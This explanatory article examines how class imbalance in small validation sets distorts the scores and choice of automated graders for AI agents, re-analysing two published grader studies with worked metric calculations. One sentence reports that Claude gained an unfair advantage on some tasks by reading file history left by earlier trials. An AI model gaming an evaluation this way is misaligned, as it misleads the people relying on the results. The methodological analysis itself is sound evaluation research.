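# How a shortage of successful tasks in small evaluation sets affects automated graders

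## What graders do and how they are checked

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with access to tools, that works through a task in many steps. It may browse websites, edit files, run code or tap through phone apps. Increasingly, a second AI system decides whether the agent completed the task. This grader, which can be a model or an agent, gives a verdict of pass or fail. Researchers also call it a judge, verifier or reward model.

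Graders make mistakes, so their developers test them on attempts whose true outcomes are known. These test sets can be small, and few of the attempts in them succeed when the tasks are hard or the agent is weak. A grader that rejects almost every attempt will then agree with the known outcomes most of the time. The shortage of successes may also make graders more likely to reject attempts, though the mechanism is less obvious.

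### Why developers use automated graders

Agent evaluations produce more work than people can comfortably read. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), which presents a shared system for testing agents, reports 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks (fixed collections of tasks). At ten minutes per attempt, one person would need about 3,600 hours to grade them all, close to two years of full-time work. *Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes human grading as subjective as well as expensive.

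A hand-written check, a script that inspects the result, is cheaper than a model grader and gives the same answer every time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends such checks wherever they are possible. But they can be brittle. The guide describes one that penalised the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. Each new task also needs its own script, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason that benchmarks for phone agents increasingly rely on model graders. A model can grade free-form work and solutions that nobody foresaw, but its verdicts on the same attempt may differ between runs, and they need to be checked against human verdicts.

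Developers also use graders to train agents, which makes grading errors more harmful. In reinforcement learning, a training method that makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, developers can use the grader's verdict as the reward. A grader that passes failed attempts then trains the agent to repeat those failures. If the grader rejects every attempt, the agent has nothing to learn from, since good and bad attempts receive the same reward.

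### What a verdict is

The grader usually receives the task instruction and a record of what the agent did. Sometimes it can also inspect the outcome, which is the state of the environment after the agent finishes. The record and the outcome can disagree. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

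Grading prompts are often simple. A prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for graders, contains one instruction and the record of one attempt. The grader must give an analysis and a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. The default prompt in Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is similar. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, it contains one question, one submission and one criterion, and the model must answer C for correct or I for incorrect.

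Developers could instead ask for a mark out of five. *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar on hamel.dev, argues against this because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to choose middle scores when they are unsure. Some graders do produce a score internally, and these need an acceptance threshold, the score above which the verdict is a pass.

### Comparing verdicts with known outcomes

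To find out how good a grader is, its developer runs it on a validation set, a collection of attempts that each have a reference label. The reference label is the outcome treated as true. It may come from software tests, a known correct answer, or people who read the record and judge the outcome.

Human labels are imperfect, so a grader can be marked wrong for contradicting a label that was itself wrong. Wang and colleagues recruited nine graduate students and had two to four of them independently label each phone-agent attempt. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Anthropic advises developers to refine a task if two experts working separately would not reach the same verdict on it.

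Suppose a developer has ten labelled attempts, of which three succeeded and seven failed. The grader passes two of the three successes and, mistakenly, two of the seven failures. The numbers are invented, and four counts hold everything there is to know about them:

| | Attempt truly succeeded | Attempt truly failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader gives a pass | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Grader gives a fail | 1 | 5 | 6 |
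| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Statisticians call the two correct passes true positives and the two mistaken passes false positives. The five correct rejections are true negatives, and the rejected success is a false negative. "Positive" here means a successful attempt. In safety research it often means a violation, so precision and recall in those papers may describe how well a grader identifies violations rather than successes.

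The bottom row gives the base rate, the share of attempts in the set that truly succeeded, which is 30%. A set with a base rate far from 50% has a class imbalance. The base rate depends on the agent and the tasks, not the grader, so a stronger agent would raise it on the same tasks.

The other measures describe the grader. The last column of the next table shows their values for an always-no grader, an imaginary grader that rejects every attempt without looking at it.

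| Measure | Definition | Grader in the example | Always-no grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of true successes that the grader accepts | 2 of 3 (67%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| Specificity | Share of true failures that the grader rejects | 5 of 7 (71%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Precision | Share of accepted attempts that truly succeeded | 2 of 4 (50%) | undefined |
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that match the reference label | 7 of 10 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
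| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | 69% | 50% |

Some papers call accuracy "alignment" or "human alignment" because the reference labels come from people. Precision is undefined for the always-no grader because the denominator, the number of tasks accepted, is zero. Software often reports it as zero anyway.

The two graders have the same accuracy, even though one finds two of the three successes and the other, which always answers "no", finds none. Accuracy counts correct verdicts of both kinds, and most of them are on failures. Google's online machine learning course gives a more extreme example, in which positives make up 1% of a set and a model that always predicts "negative" scores 99%. The machine learning library scikit-learn includes a classifier that ignores its input and can return the same answer every time, which developers can use as a baseline for their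 real models. The always-no grader serves the same purpose. If a grader's accuracy does not exceed one minus the base rate, accuracy gives no reason to prefer it to rejecting everything.

### What "class imbalance biases the grader" can mean

People who say this can mean three different things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

On the mildest reading, a shortage of successful tasks makes the grader's score misleading but doesn't change its verdicts. The always-no grader's 70% is an example. Arithmetic is enough to show this, and a reader who has all four counts can correct for it.

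On a second reading, the shortage affects the developer's choice of grader. A developer who keeps whichever candidate has the highest accuracy on a set of mostly failures will tend to keep a strict one, because strictness helps on the seven cases in ten that are failures and hurts only on the three that are successes. No grader has to change for this to happen, since the test set makes one that was already strict look best. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Balanced Accuracy* that accuracy can pick the wrong grader in this way. They recommend choosing by balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight regardless of how many there are of each. Anthropic met a related problem while building tests for web search. A team that tests only whether a model searches when it should may end up with a model that searches for almost everything.

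On the strongest reading, the grader would pass an attempt in a balanced set but fail the same attempt in a set of mostly failures. Low recall on a skewed set does not establish this causal claim, because the grader might have rejected the same successes in any set. Bhonsle and colleagues raised the possibility after a trial in which their agent completed two of ten tasks. To test it, a researcher has to keep the attempts the same, vary the mix of cases the grader is exposed to, and see whether its verdicts change.

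### How the mix of cases could reach the grader

"Some exposure" is the difficult part. Developers commonly freeze a grader before they use it widely. *Skill Coverage* (2026), for example, first compared a model's labels with those of two human annotators on a sample of cases. It then froze the prompt, the evidence format and the rules for turning answers into labels, and applied them to every case from then on.

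A fixed grader that sees one attempt at a time has no access to the base rate. When it grades the fourth attempt in the set of ten, the request contains the instruction, the record of that attempt and the grading guidelines. The request would be the same if the other nine attempts were all successes. The model also carries nothing over from earlier requests by default. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, which documents the standard way for programs to call its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning the program has to send the full conversation each time. The grader's verdict on a borderline attempt may still vary because, as UK AISI notes, graders often run with some randomness switched on, but that variation is unrelated to the rest of the set.

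Sets with few successes, however, often contain harder tasks, and their successes may be less obvious, so a fixed grader could well have lower recall on them. The cause would then be the attempts, which the grader does see, rather than the shortage of successes. Adding easy successes to the set would raise the grader's average recall without changing its verdicts on the hard ones.

For the base rate itself to influence verdicts, then, it needs a route into the grader. There are four plausible ones.

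A shortage of successes can affect a grader most directly through its prompt. Developers often include a few labelled attempts as examples, and the hamel.dev guide suggests setting aside 10 to 20% of the labelled cases for this. If nearly all the examples are failures, the grader might be more likely to mark new attempts as failures. Earlier cases can have the same effect if the developer grades many attempts in one conversation. A grader that is itself an agent might also find earlier cases without being shown them. Anthropic has seen Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the file history left by previous trials.

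A shortage of successes in training data can also bias a grader. A developer can turn a general model into a grader by training it on labelled attempts, which adjusts the model to reduce its overall error on those attempts. When nine in ten are failures, a tendency to reject adds little to that error. The grader would keep this tendency after training, even on sets where successes are common.

The base rate can also affect a grader's verdicts through the acceptance threshold, even if the model stays the same. Scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* describes how a developer can search for the threshold that maximises a chosen measure on labelled data, which changes the verdicts but not the underlying scores. Suppose the grader in the invented example had scored the attempts from 0 to 1, giving 0.9 to a success, 0.8 and 0.7 to two failures, 0.6 to another success,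 and less than 0.5 to the remaining six attempts. A threshold of 0.5 produces the counts in the table. Raising it to 0.85 leaves a single pass, which is correct, so accuracy rises from 70% to 80% while recall falls from two successes in three to one in three. A developer tuning for accuracy would choose the higher threshold, while one tuning for balanced accuracy would choose the lower, which scores 69% against 67%.

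Lastly, developers revise their graders repeatedly by running them on labelled cases, looking at where they disagree with the labels, and rewriting the prompt or replacing a component. Husain and Shankar, in the hamel.dev guide, point out that each round lets information from those cases influence the grader, even if none of the cases appears in its prompt. When most of the cases are failures, most of the possible errors are mistaken passes, and a developer who fixes mistakes as they turn up may add one strict condition after another. Software that rewrites prompts automatically can do the same over hundreds or thousands of trial runs. The guide recommends having 30 to 50 passes and as many fails among the cases used for revision, and keeping a separate test set that has not influenced the grader.

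When a person or an optimising program sets a grader's threshold or revises the grader, a skewed set leads them to make it stricter, and the stricter grader then gives different verdicts on the same attempts. Labelled examples and training data can make a grader lean towards "fail" without any such decision. This can happen even when the developer wants an even-handed grader, because of the cases that happened to be available.

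## Two published cases where few tasks succeeded

Bhonsle and colleagues suggested that a shortage of successes can change a grader's verdicts. Their grader accepted neither of the two successful attempts in a set of ten. They published enough figures to reconstruct most of its verdicts and compare them with its verdicts on a set where most attempts succeeded. A 2024 study of coding agents allows another check, because the same graders judged three agents, one of which succeeded about half as often as the others.

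### A grader built on checklists

Bhonsle and colleagues wanted a grader that could judge any kind of task without a hand-written rubric. Their grader turns the task description into a checklist of yes-or-no questions and drops those that are redundant or only loosely related to the task. For each remaining question, it searches the agent's log, which often runs to more than 2,000 lines. It splits the log into short chunks, summarises them, picks the relevant ones and extracts passages as evidence. A single model call answers the questions that need only reasoning, and a team of agents that can browse the web and run code answers the rest. A final model call takes all of this and gives a yes or no on the whole task.

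In one example from the paper, the task was to give a city's name without abbreviations, and the agent answered "St. Petersburg". The grader marked two of the three checklist questions yes, but it counted "St." as an abbreviation and marked the attempt as failed.

A checklist can make a grader strict regardless of the base rate. Suppose an attempt passes only if the grader answers yes to every question, and the grader wrongly answers no to one question in ten. If those errors are independent, the grader rejects about 41% of successful attempts with a five-question checklist and about 65% with a ten-question one. Some questions may also be impossible to pass. For example, in a role-play task that cast the agent as the vampire hunter Van Helsing, one checklist question was whether the agent had travelled to a village on the border of Wallachia.

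For comparison, Bhonsle and colleagues used a plain grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which saw only the task and the agent's final output.

### Two successes in ten

The attempts came from Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent. For the first trial, Bhonsle and colleagues randomly sampled ten tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research and reasoning, and eleven from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. The agent succeeded on two GAIA tasks and eight programming tasks, so the two sets are skewed in opposite directions.

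They used both sets to find the grader's weaknesses and revise it. Version v0 was the initial implementation. Versions v1a to v1d each upgraded one component, and v2 upgraded the checklist generator again. These versions ran on GPT-4o, but the trial also included v0 on the open model Llama 3.2, and v1d on Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The paper gives percentages, from which the following counts can be worked out:

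| Grader | GAIA: successes accepted (of 2) | GAIA: failures accepted (of 8) | GAIA: accuracy | BigCodeBench: successes accepted (of 8) | BigCodeBench: failures accepted (of 3) | BigCodeBench: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 0 | 1 | 70% | 1 | 1 | 27% |
| v1a | 0 | 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 | 45% |
| v1b | 0 | 2 | 60% | 4 | 2 | 45% |
| v1c and v1d | 0 | 1 | 70% | 6 | 3 | 55% |
| v2 | 0 | 1 | 70% | 8 | 1 | 91% |
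| v0 on Llama 3.2 | 1 | 3 | 60% | 6 | 3 | 55% |
| v1d on Llama 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 1 | 0 | 36% |
| v1d on Qwen 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 80% | 7 | 2 | 73% |
| Always-no grader | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 27% |

No GPT-4o version accepted either of the two GAIA successes. Bhonsle and colleagues write that this was true of every variant, but their table shows that v0 on Llama accepted one and v1d on Qwen accepted both. They saw the judge's behaviour as overly conservative and named the mix of cases as one contributing factor: "This skew may have biased the Judge toward negative classifications."

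The counts suggest that the GPT-4o versions were unable to tell successes from failures, more than that they were reluctant to pass anything. Two of the ten attempts had truly succeeded, and the versions accepted one or two, which is roughly the right number, but they accepted the wrong ones. Versions v1a and v1b each accepted two failures, as a grader picking two attempts at random would do 62% of the time. However, two successes are too few to estimate recall with any confidence.

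Accuracy did not distinguish the better grader from the worse one. Version v1d scored 80% on both Llama and Qwen, but its balanced accuracy was 50% on Llama and 88% on Qwen. On Llama, it rejected all ten attempts, including two successes. On Qwen, it accepted both successes and two failures. Every GPT-4o version did worse than rejecting every attempt would have.

With v1d, Llama, GPT-4o and Qwen judged the same ten attempts. Llama accepted none, GPT-4o one and Qwen four. The skew was the same for all three, so it cannot explain why they differed. It might still have biased all three towards "no", but a strong bias seems unlikely because Qwen accepted twice as many attempts as had succeeded.

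The developers read the logs, found that Qwen reasoned poorly and wrote worse checklist questions, and kept GPT-4o even though both of the other models had scored higher on GAIA with v1d. The skew did not lead them to choose the strictest candidate either.

### The same graders where most attempts succeeded

If a set of mostly failures makes a grader lean towards "no", a set of mostly successes should make it lean towards "yes". BigCodeBench, where most attempts succeeded, offers a rough test. Version v0 was already strict there, although strictness lowers accuracy on such a set. It accepted only one of the eight successes and scored 27%, the same as an always-no grader. Version v1d on Llama was also strict, accepting one of the eleven attempts on BigCodeBench after accepting none of the ten on GAIA.

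Version v2 of the grader accepted all eight successes and only one of the three failures. The eleven attempts had not changed since v0, so this large improvement came from revising the grader. Bhonsle and colleagues' main concern about v0 was that its checklist contained too many sanity checks. That would explain its low recall on BigCodeBench without reference to the base rate.

It is also unclear how the base rate could have influenced this grader, which judges one attempt at a time from the task description and the log. The paper describes no labelled examples in its prompts, no training on labelled attempts and no acceptance threshold tuned on them. The base rate could still have influenced the grader through revision, since the developers studied its errors on these sets. But v0 missed both GAIA successes before any revision, and the two sets the developers worked from were nearly balanced,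 with ten successes and eleven failures in total.

One revision also went against the expected pattern. The concern listed for v1d was that poor checklists caused mistaken passes, which might lead a developer to add stricter conditions. The next version, v2, rejected more of the BigCodeBench failures, but it accepted more of the successes too. Its counts on GAIA stayed the same.

The later versions' results fit the bias explanation better. Version v2 accepted one of the ten GAIA attempts and nine of the eleven on BigCodeBench, so it leaned towards the more common outcome on both. Versions v1c and v1d also accepted nine on BigCodeBench, including all three failures. However, each version used the same grader on both benchmarks, so revision could have made the grader strict on one and lenient on the other only by changing how it treated research questions and programming problems.

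A simpler explanation is that the tasks differ. On a programming problem, the grader can read the agent's code. On a research question, it may need the right answer, and Bhonsle and colleagues deliberately kept the grader from solving the task itself. They describe a question about who wrote a paper on menu design, where the grader relied on the agent's log and passed a wrong answer. A grader with this weakness will pass wrong answers and fail right ones on GAIA, whatever the mix of successes and failures.

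### The balanced set that followed

Bhonsle and colleagues then built a larger GAIA set with 21 successes and 21 failures. On this set their newest version, v3, accepted 14 of the successes and rejected 12 of the failures. Recall was 67%, up from zero for v2 on the first set, and specificity fell from 88% to 57%.

Accuracy also fell, from 70% to 62%, but the newer result is better. A grader that always answered no would have scored 80% on the first set and 50% on the second, so the actual grader went from ten points below that baseline to twelve points above it. The plain GPT-4o grader scored 57% on the new set, and v3 gave two more correct verdicts out of 42, which is the 4.76-point improvement the paper reports in its abstract.

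It would be easy to conclude that balancing the set cured the grader of its bias. But several things changed at once:

- The sample grew from 10 attempts to 42, so most of the attempts were new.
- The first set mixed GAIA's three difficulty levels, while the second contained only level 1 tasks, the easiest.
- The developers gradually raised the number of turns the agent could take, which gave it more chances to succeed and may have changed what its successes looked like.
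- The grader moved from v2 to v3, with better retrieval of evidence from the log. The main concern about v2 had been that its evidence included values from irrelevant parts of the log.

Any of these could have raised recall. Running v2 on the new set, or v3 on the old one, would have separated the effect of the grader from that of the attempts, but the paper reports neither. Testing whether revising a grader on a skewed set makes it strict would require another experiment, in which developers could revise one copy of v0 on mostly failures and another on a balanced set, then run both on the same unseen attempts.

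Bhonsle and colleagues make a weaker claim about the new results than they did about the first set. They write that the balanced data gave "better visibility into the system's true capabilities". The figures support this claim about measurement, because recall can take 22 different values with 21 successes but only three with two successes.

### Percentages that do not fit the counts

Some of the published figures are inconsistent with the stated numbers of successes and failures. For the first GAIA set, the paper gives the plain GPT-4o grader 60% accuracy, 100% recall and 42.86% for both precision and specificity. With the stated two successes and eight failures, specificity would have to be a multiple of 12.5%, so it could not be 42.86%. All four percentages fit a set of three successes and seven failures in which the grader accepted every success and four of the failures.

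The same grader's figures for BigCodeBench imply nine successes and two failures, but the paper states eight and three. Its figures for the later GAIA set imply 23 successes and 19 failures, but the paper states 21 of each. Bhonsle and colleagues may have scored the plain grader against different labels or a different run of the agent. Either way, its scores are not strictly comparable with the checklist grader's, so the table above leaves it out.

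The rows for the checklist grader fit the stated counts better. On the first two sets, the only mismatch is v1b's precision on BigCodeBench, which should be 67% rather than 75%. On the later GAIA set, v3's precision should be 61% rather than 67%.

The later BigCodeBench set had 28 successes and 10 failures. The paper reports a specificity of 33.33% for both graders, which is impossible with 10 failures. It also reports an accuracy of 73.68% for v3, or 28 correct verdicts out of 38, which is the same score a grader would get by accepting every attempt. The 10.52-point improvement over the plain grader is therefore weak evidence that v3 could recognise a failed program.

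### Requirements instead of whole tasks

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had an even more severe shortage of successful tasks in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. They built DevAI, a collection of 55 small AI development projects, and gave them to three coding agents: MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands. MetaGPT completed none of the projects, and the other two completed one each.

High agreement is easy to reach on labels like these. The study's plain language-model grader, which was given only the agents' output, judged that no agent had completed any project. Its verdicts on whole projects therefore matched the human ones on all 55 for MetaGPT and on 54 of 55 for each of the other agents, where it missed the one project that the human graders had judged complete.

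DevAI avoids this problem by dividing its projects into 365 requirements. For example, the requirements for a system that recognises emotion in speech include loading a particular dataset and saving a chart of the errors to a particular file. Ignoring dependencies between requirements, people judged that MetaGPT had met 22.13% of them, GPT-Pilot 44.80% and OpenHands 42.89%. That gives each agent roughly 80 to 165 positive cases instead of at most one.

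Three experts among the paper's authors assigned the labels. They first worked separately, with each pair disagreeing on about 10 to 30% of the requirements, and then debated the differences until they reached a consensus. For the conference version of the paper, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited ten more evaluators to check seven randomly chosen projects. The majority view of the ten matched the consensus on 95% of the requirements, so the labels seem fairly reliable, at least for OpenHands, which produced the sampled work.

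The study compared two kinds of grader, each in two settings. The plain grader is a language model that judges from the material it receives. The agentic grader can map the files in a project, locate the ones a requirement mentions and read them before it decides. In the black-box setting, the grader had only what the agent being graded produced. In the grey-box setting, it also had a record of that agent's steps, which the researchers collected by hand.

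In the black-box setting, the plain grader agreed with the human consensus on 84.15% of requirements for MetaGPT, 65.30% for GPT-Pilot and 60.38% for OpenHands. Zhuge and colleagues warn that the MetaGPT figure is misleading, because MetaGPT meets so few requirements that a grader can easily be right by marking them unmet. A grader that marked every requirement unmet would have scored 77.87%, 55.20% and 57.11%, so the plain grader beat it by about six, ten and three points.

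The 84.15% was also slightly higher than the score of one of the human experts, whose first verdicts on MetaGPT matched the consensus 83.33% of the time.

### Estimating how many successes the grader found

The paper gives no recall figures for these verdicts, but they can be estimated from the percentages it does give. For MetaGPT, people judged that 22.13% of the requirements were met, while the plain grader accepted 19.39%. If the two had never accepted the same requirement, they would have disagreed on the sum of these, 41.52%. They actually disagreed on 15.85%. Each requirement that both accepted removes two disagreements from the total, one from each list, so the overlap must be half the difference between 41.52% and 15.85%, or about 12.8% of all requirements. Dividing by the 22.13% that were truly met gives a recall of about 58%. In general:

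recall = (share truly met + share accepted + agreement − 1) ÷ (2 × share truly met)

This assumes that the agreement rate and the two acceptance rates refer to the same labels. The paper also has a stricter set of labels, which count a requirement as met only if the requirements it depends on are also met. The agreement rate cannot be based on the stricter labels. Under them, people accepted 6.55% of MetaGPT's requirements and the grader accepted 1.63%, so the two could have disagreed on at most 8.18%, which is less than the agreement rate implies. The results are still approximate, because the percentages fit a total of 366 requirements rather than 365, and the GPT-Pilot figures do not quite yield whole numbers.

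| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met, according to people | 22.13% | 44.80% | 42.89% |
| Agreement of an always-no grader | 77.87% | 55.20% | 57.11% |
| **Plain grader, black-box** | | | |
| Requirements accepted | 19.39% | 12.56% | 11.47% |
| Agreement | 84.15% | 65.30% | 60.38% |
| Estimated recall | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| Estimated specificity | 92% | 98% | 93% |
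| **Plain grader, grey-box** | | | |
| Requirements accepted | 28.68% | 38.79% | 43.16% |
| Agreement | 68.86% | 71.85% | 70.76% |
| Estimated recall | 44% | 62% | 66% |
| **Agentic grader, black-box** | | | |
| Requirements accepted | 25.40% | 53.00% | 42.62% |
| Agreement | 88.52% | 83.88% | 90.44% |
| Estimated recall | 81% | 91% | 89% |

In the black-box setting, the plain grader was least strict with MetaGPT, the system with the fewest successes. It accepted about 58% of the requirements that MetaGPT had met, compared with 25% for GPT-Pilot and 17% for OpenHands. It also accepted a larger share of MetaGPT's requirements overall, although MetaGPT had met about half as many as the other two systems. If a shortage of successes made this grader stricter, it should have been strictest with MetaGPT.

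The skew explains only part of the plain grader's high agreement on MetaGPT. The grader's balanced accuracy is about 75% on MetaGPT, 62% on GPT-Pilot and 55% on OpenHands, so it judged MetaGPT's work most accurately. The skew widened the gap between MetaGPT and GPT-Pilot from about 13 points in balanced accuracy to 19 in agreement.

But the order reverses in the grey-box setting, where the plain grader could see the record of the agent's steps. Its recall was lowest for MetaGPT and highest for OpenHands, and its agreement on MetaGPT fell to 68.86%, nine points worse than rejecting everything. Neither ordering is much evidence of how the base rate affects a grader's strictness, because there are only three agents and the trend depends on what the grader can see. The agents also produced very different amounts of code. MetaGPT saved an average of 11 lines per project, compared with 97 for OpenHands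 and 273 for GPT-Pilot.

### What changed when the base rate stayed the same

Comparing the two settings for a single agent is more informative because the attempts and labels are the same in both. The plain grader's recall on OpenHands rose from about 17% to 66% when it received the record of the agent's steps. OpenHands had actually met 42.89% of the requirements in both settings, so the base rate cannot have caused the change. The agentic grader's recall was about 89% without the record.

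Zhuge and colleagues added the agentic grader's components one at a time, again on OpenHands' work. With only the component that gives the verdict, the grader agreed with people on 65.03% of requirements. Agreement rose to 75.95% when it had a map of the project's files, to 82.24% when it could also read the files, and to 90.44% when it could also locate the files relevant to each requirement. Its prompt includes an instruction to base the verdict solely on the evidence provided. A grader that follows such an instruction but never opens the right file can do little except reject the requirement, so missing evidence may look like strictness.

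The same could be true of the checklist grader on GAIA. Bhonsle and colleagues named poor evidence extraction as the main concern about v1a. After v1d, they made two upgrades, to the checklist generator in v2 and to evidence retrieval in v3.

Gathering more evidence does not always help. A 2026 survey, which shares the title *Agent-as-a-Judge* with the 2024 study, compared five agentic graders on three benchmarks and found uneven gains on the ones based on human preferences.

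The 2024 graders ran on a model that is now old, and newer models can match human verdicts much more closely even when full successes are uncommon. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow written skill guides, used GPT-5.5 to grade Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 tasks, and the grader agreed with human verdicts on 96% of decisions. Two runs of the grader differed from each other about as often as either differed from the human verdicts. When the agent worked without the skill guide, people gave it a strict completion score of 28%, and the two grader runs gave it 28% and 30%. A grader biased towards "no" because successes were scarce would have given a lower score than people did.

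Zhuge and colleagues also gave the agentic grader a memory of its past judgments, hoping that this would help with requirements that depend on one another. Agreement on OpenHands was 87.97% with the memory and planning components and 90.16% without them, and they left both out of the final design. They suspected that once the grader had passed one requirement, it became too likely to pass the next. The same tendency could make a grader harsher after a run of failures, but they reported only the change in agreement. Requirements within a project are also related in ways that separate tasks usually are not, so the effect may not occur with separate tasks.

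## How the base rate changes a grader's score

In published comparisons, the attempts usually change along with the base rate, so it is hard to tell which one changed a grader's score. Arithmetic can separate the two effects. Suppose a grader accepts 60% of successful attempts (its recall) and rejects 90% of failed ones (its specificity) in every set. Its false-accept rate, the share of failures it passes, is then 10%. Because these rates stay fixed, any change in the grader's score from one set to another comes from the base rate.

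### One grader at four base rates

Two further measures are common in papers on graders. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Cohen's kappa compares the grader's agreement with the reference labels to the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

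Chance agreement is how often the grader would match the labels if it passed the same number of attempts at random. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts succeeded. The grader accepts 30 of the successes and 95 of the 950 failures, so it passes 12.5% of all attempts, and 88.5% of its verdicts are correct. Random passes at that rate would match the labels 0.05 × 0.125 + 0.95 × 0.875 = 83.75% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.885 − 0.8375) ÷ (1 − 0.8375), or 0.29.

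The same calculation at four base rates, each with 1,000 attempts, gives:

| | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 30 of 50 | 120 of 200 | 300 of 500 | 480 of 800 |
| Failures accepted | 95 of 950 | 80 of 800 | 50 of 500 | 20 of 200 |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 84% | 75% | 66% |
| Accuracy of an always-no grader | 95% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Precision | 24% | 60% | 86% | 96% |
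| F1 | 34% | 60% | 71% | 74% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Reported success rate | 12.5% | 20% | 35% | 50% |

Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the shares of successes and failures. This grader is better at recognising failures than successes, so its accuracy is highest when failures are most common. The always-no grader is also most accurate then, and at a base rate of 5% its accuracy is 6.5 points higher than this grader's. Compared with rejecting everything, each correct pass adds a correct verdict and each mistaken pass removes one. A grader is therefore more accurate than the always-no grader only when more than half of its passes are correct (a precision above 50%). This grader's precision reaches 50% when one attempt in seven succeeds.

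Precision rises steeply with the base rate. At a base rate of 5%, three of every four attempts the grader passes have failed, while at 80%, nearly all the attempts it passes have succeeded. The always-no grader's precision is undefined at every base rate.

F1 gives the always-no grader zero at every base rate, but it gives a high score to a grader that passes everything when most attempts succeed. At an 80% success rate, that grader has an F1 of 89%, well above the real grader's 74%. Collot and colleagues trace this to the formula, which leaves out correctly rejected failures.

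The always-no grader also scores zero on kappa at all four base rates. The real grader's kappa peaks at 0.53, when a third of attempts succeed, and is lower at higher and lower base rates. Only balanced accuracy stays the same, at 75% for the real grader and 50% for the always-no grader, because it depends on recall and specificity alone.

### The success rate the grader reports

Developers who use a grader to score an agent usually publish the share of attempts that it passed. Some of those passes are successes it recognised and the rest are failures it let through:

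reported success rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-accept rate

A grader that passes 60% of successful tasks and 10% of failed ones overstates low success rates and understates high ones. At a true rate of 5%, successes add 3 percentage points to the score and failures add 9.5, so the score is 12.5%, two and a half times the true rate. At 20%, they add 12 and 8 points, so the score is correct. At 50%, they add 30 and 5 points, so the score is 35%.

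The report is right when the failures the grader wrongly accepts are as numerous as the successes it wrongly rejects. Setting the two equal and solving for the base rate gives the crossover point:

crossover = (1 − specificity) ÷ [(1 − specificity) + (1 − recall)]

For this grader, the crossover is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. A grader overstates success when the true success rate is below its crossover and understates it when the true rate is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result and illustrates it with a more lenient grader, which wrongly accepts 30% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes. That grader overstates success until the true rate reaches 75%.

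A strict grader can therefore make a weak agent look better than it is. The invented grader is four times as likely to reject a success as to accept a failure. But at a base rate of 5%, there are nineteen failures for every success, so in 1,000 tasks it wrongly passes 95 failures and wrongly rejects only 20 successes. An agent that never succeeded would still be scored at 10%. To avoid overstating success at a true rate of 5%, a grader with 60% recall would need a specificity of about 98%.

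A correct total is also weak evidence of a good grader. When the agent succeeds on 20% of attempts, the invented grader reports that rate exactly but gives the wrong verdict on 160 of the 1,000 attempts. The GPT-4o versions in Bhonsle and colleagues' first GAIA trial also passed roughly the right number of attempts, but the wrong ones.

Zhuge and colleagues' plain grader fits the same arithmetic. Its estimated recall and specificity on MetaGPT's requirements put its crossover, the share of met requirements at which its errors cancel out, at roughly one in six. MetaGPT had met a larger share, and the grader reported slightly too few requirements as met.

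### The argument for balanced accuracy

Often a developer mainly wants to know which of two agents is better. Suppose one agent succeeds on 20% of tasks and another on 50%. The invented grader reports 20% and 35%, so a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 15. It shrinks any gap by the same factor, because the reported rate is a straight-line function of the true one. The slope of that line is recall minus the false-accept rate, a quantity known as Youden's J:

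J = recall + specificity − 1

William Youden proposed J in 1950 for rating medical tests. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader whose verdicts are unrelated to the outcome has a J of 0, and this includes the always-no grader, which reports 0% for every agent. A negative J means that the grader passes failures at a higher rate than successes, so it would rank the better of two agents lower.

Collot and colleagues use this slope to argue that developers should choose the grader with the highest J, because a grader should preserve real differences between models. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) ÷ 2, so it ranks graders identically, and they recommend reporting it because its scale is more familiar. They also want a measure that stays the same when the mix of cases changes or when the developer swaps which outcome counts as "positive". Precision and F1 change in both cases.

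One of their examples compares two graders that look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 (8.3%) contain one. Here, a "positive" is a response that contains a violation.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found (of 83) | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms (of 917) | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 45% | 47% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

Grader B scores higher than grader A on accuracy and F1, but lower on balanced accuracy. B would also have scored higher on kappa, by 0.42 to 0.38. Accuracy is a particularly poor guide here, because a grader that never reported a violation would score 91.7%, more than either A or B.

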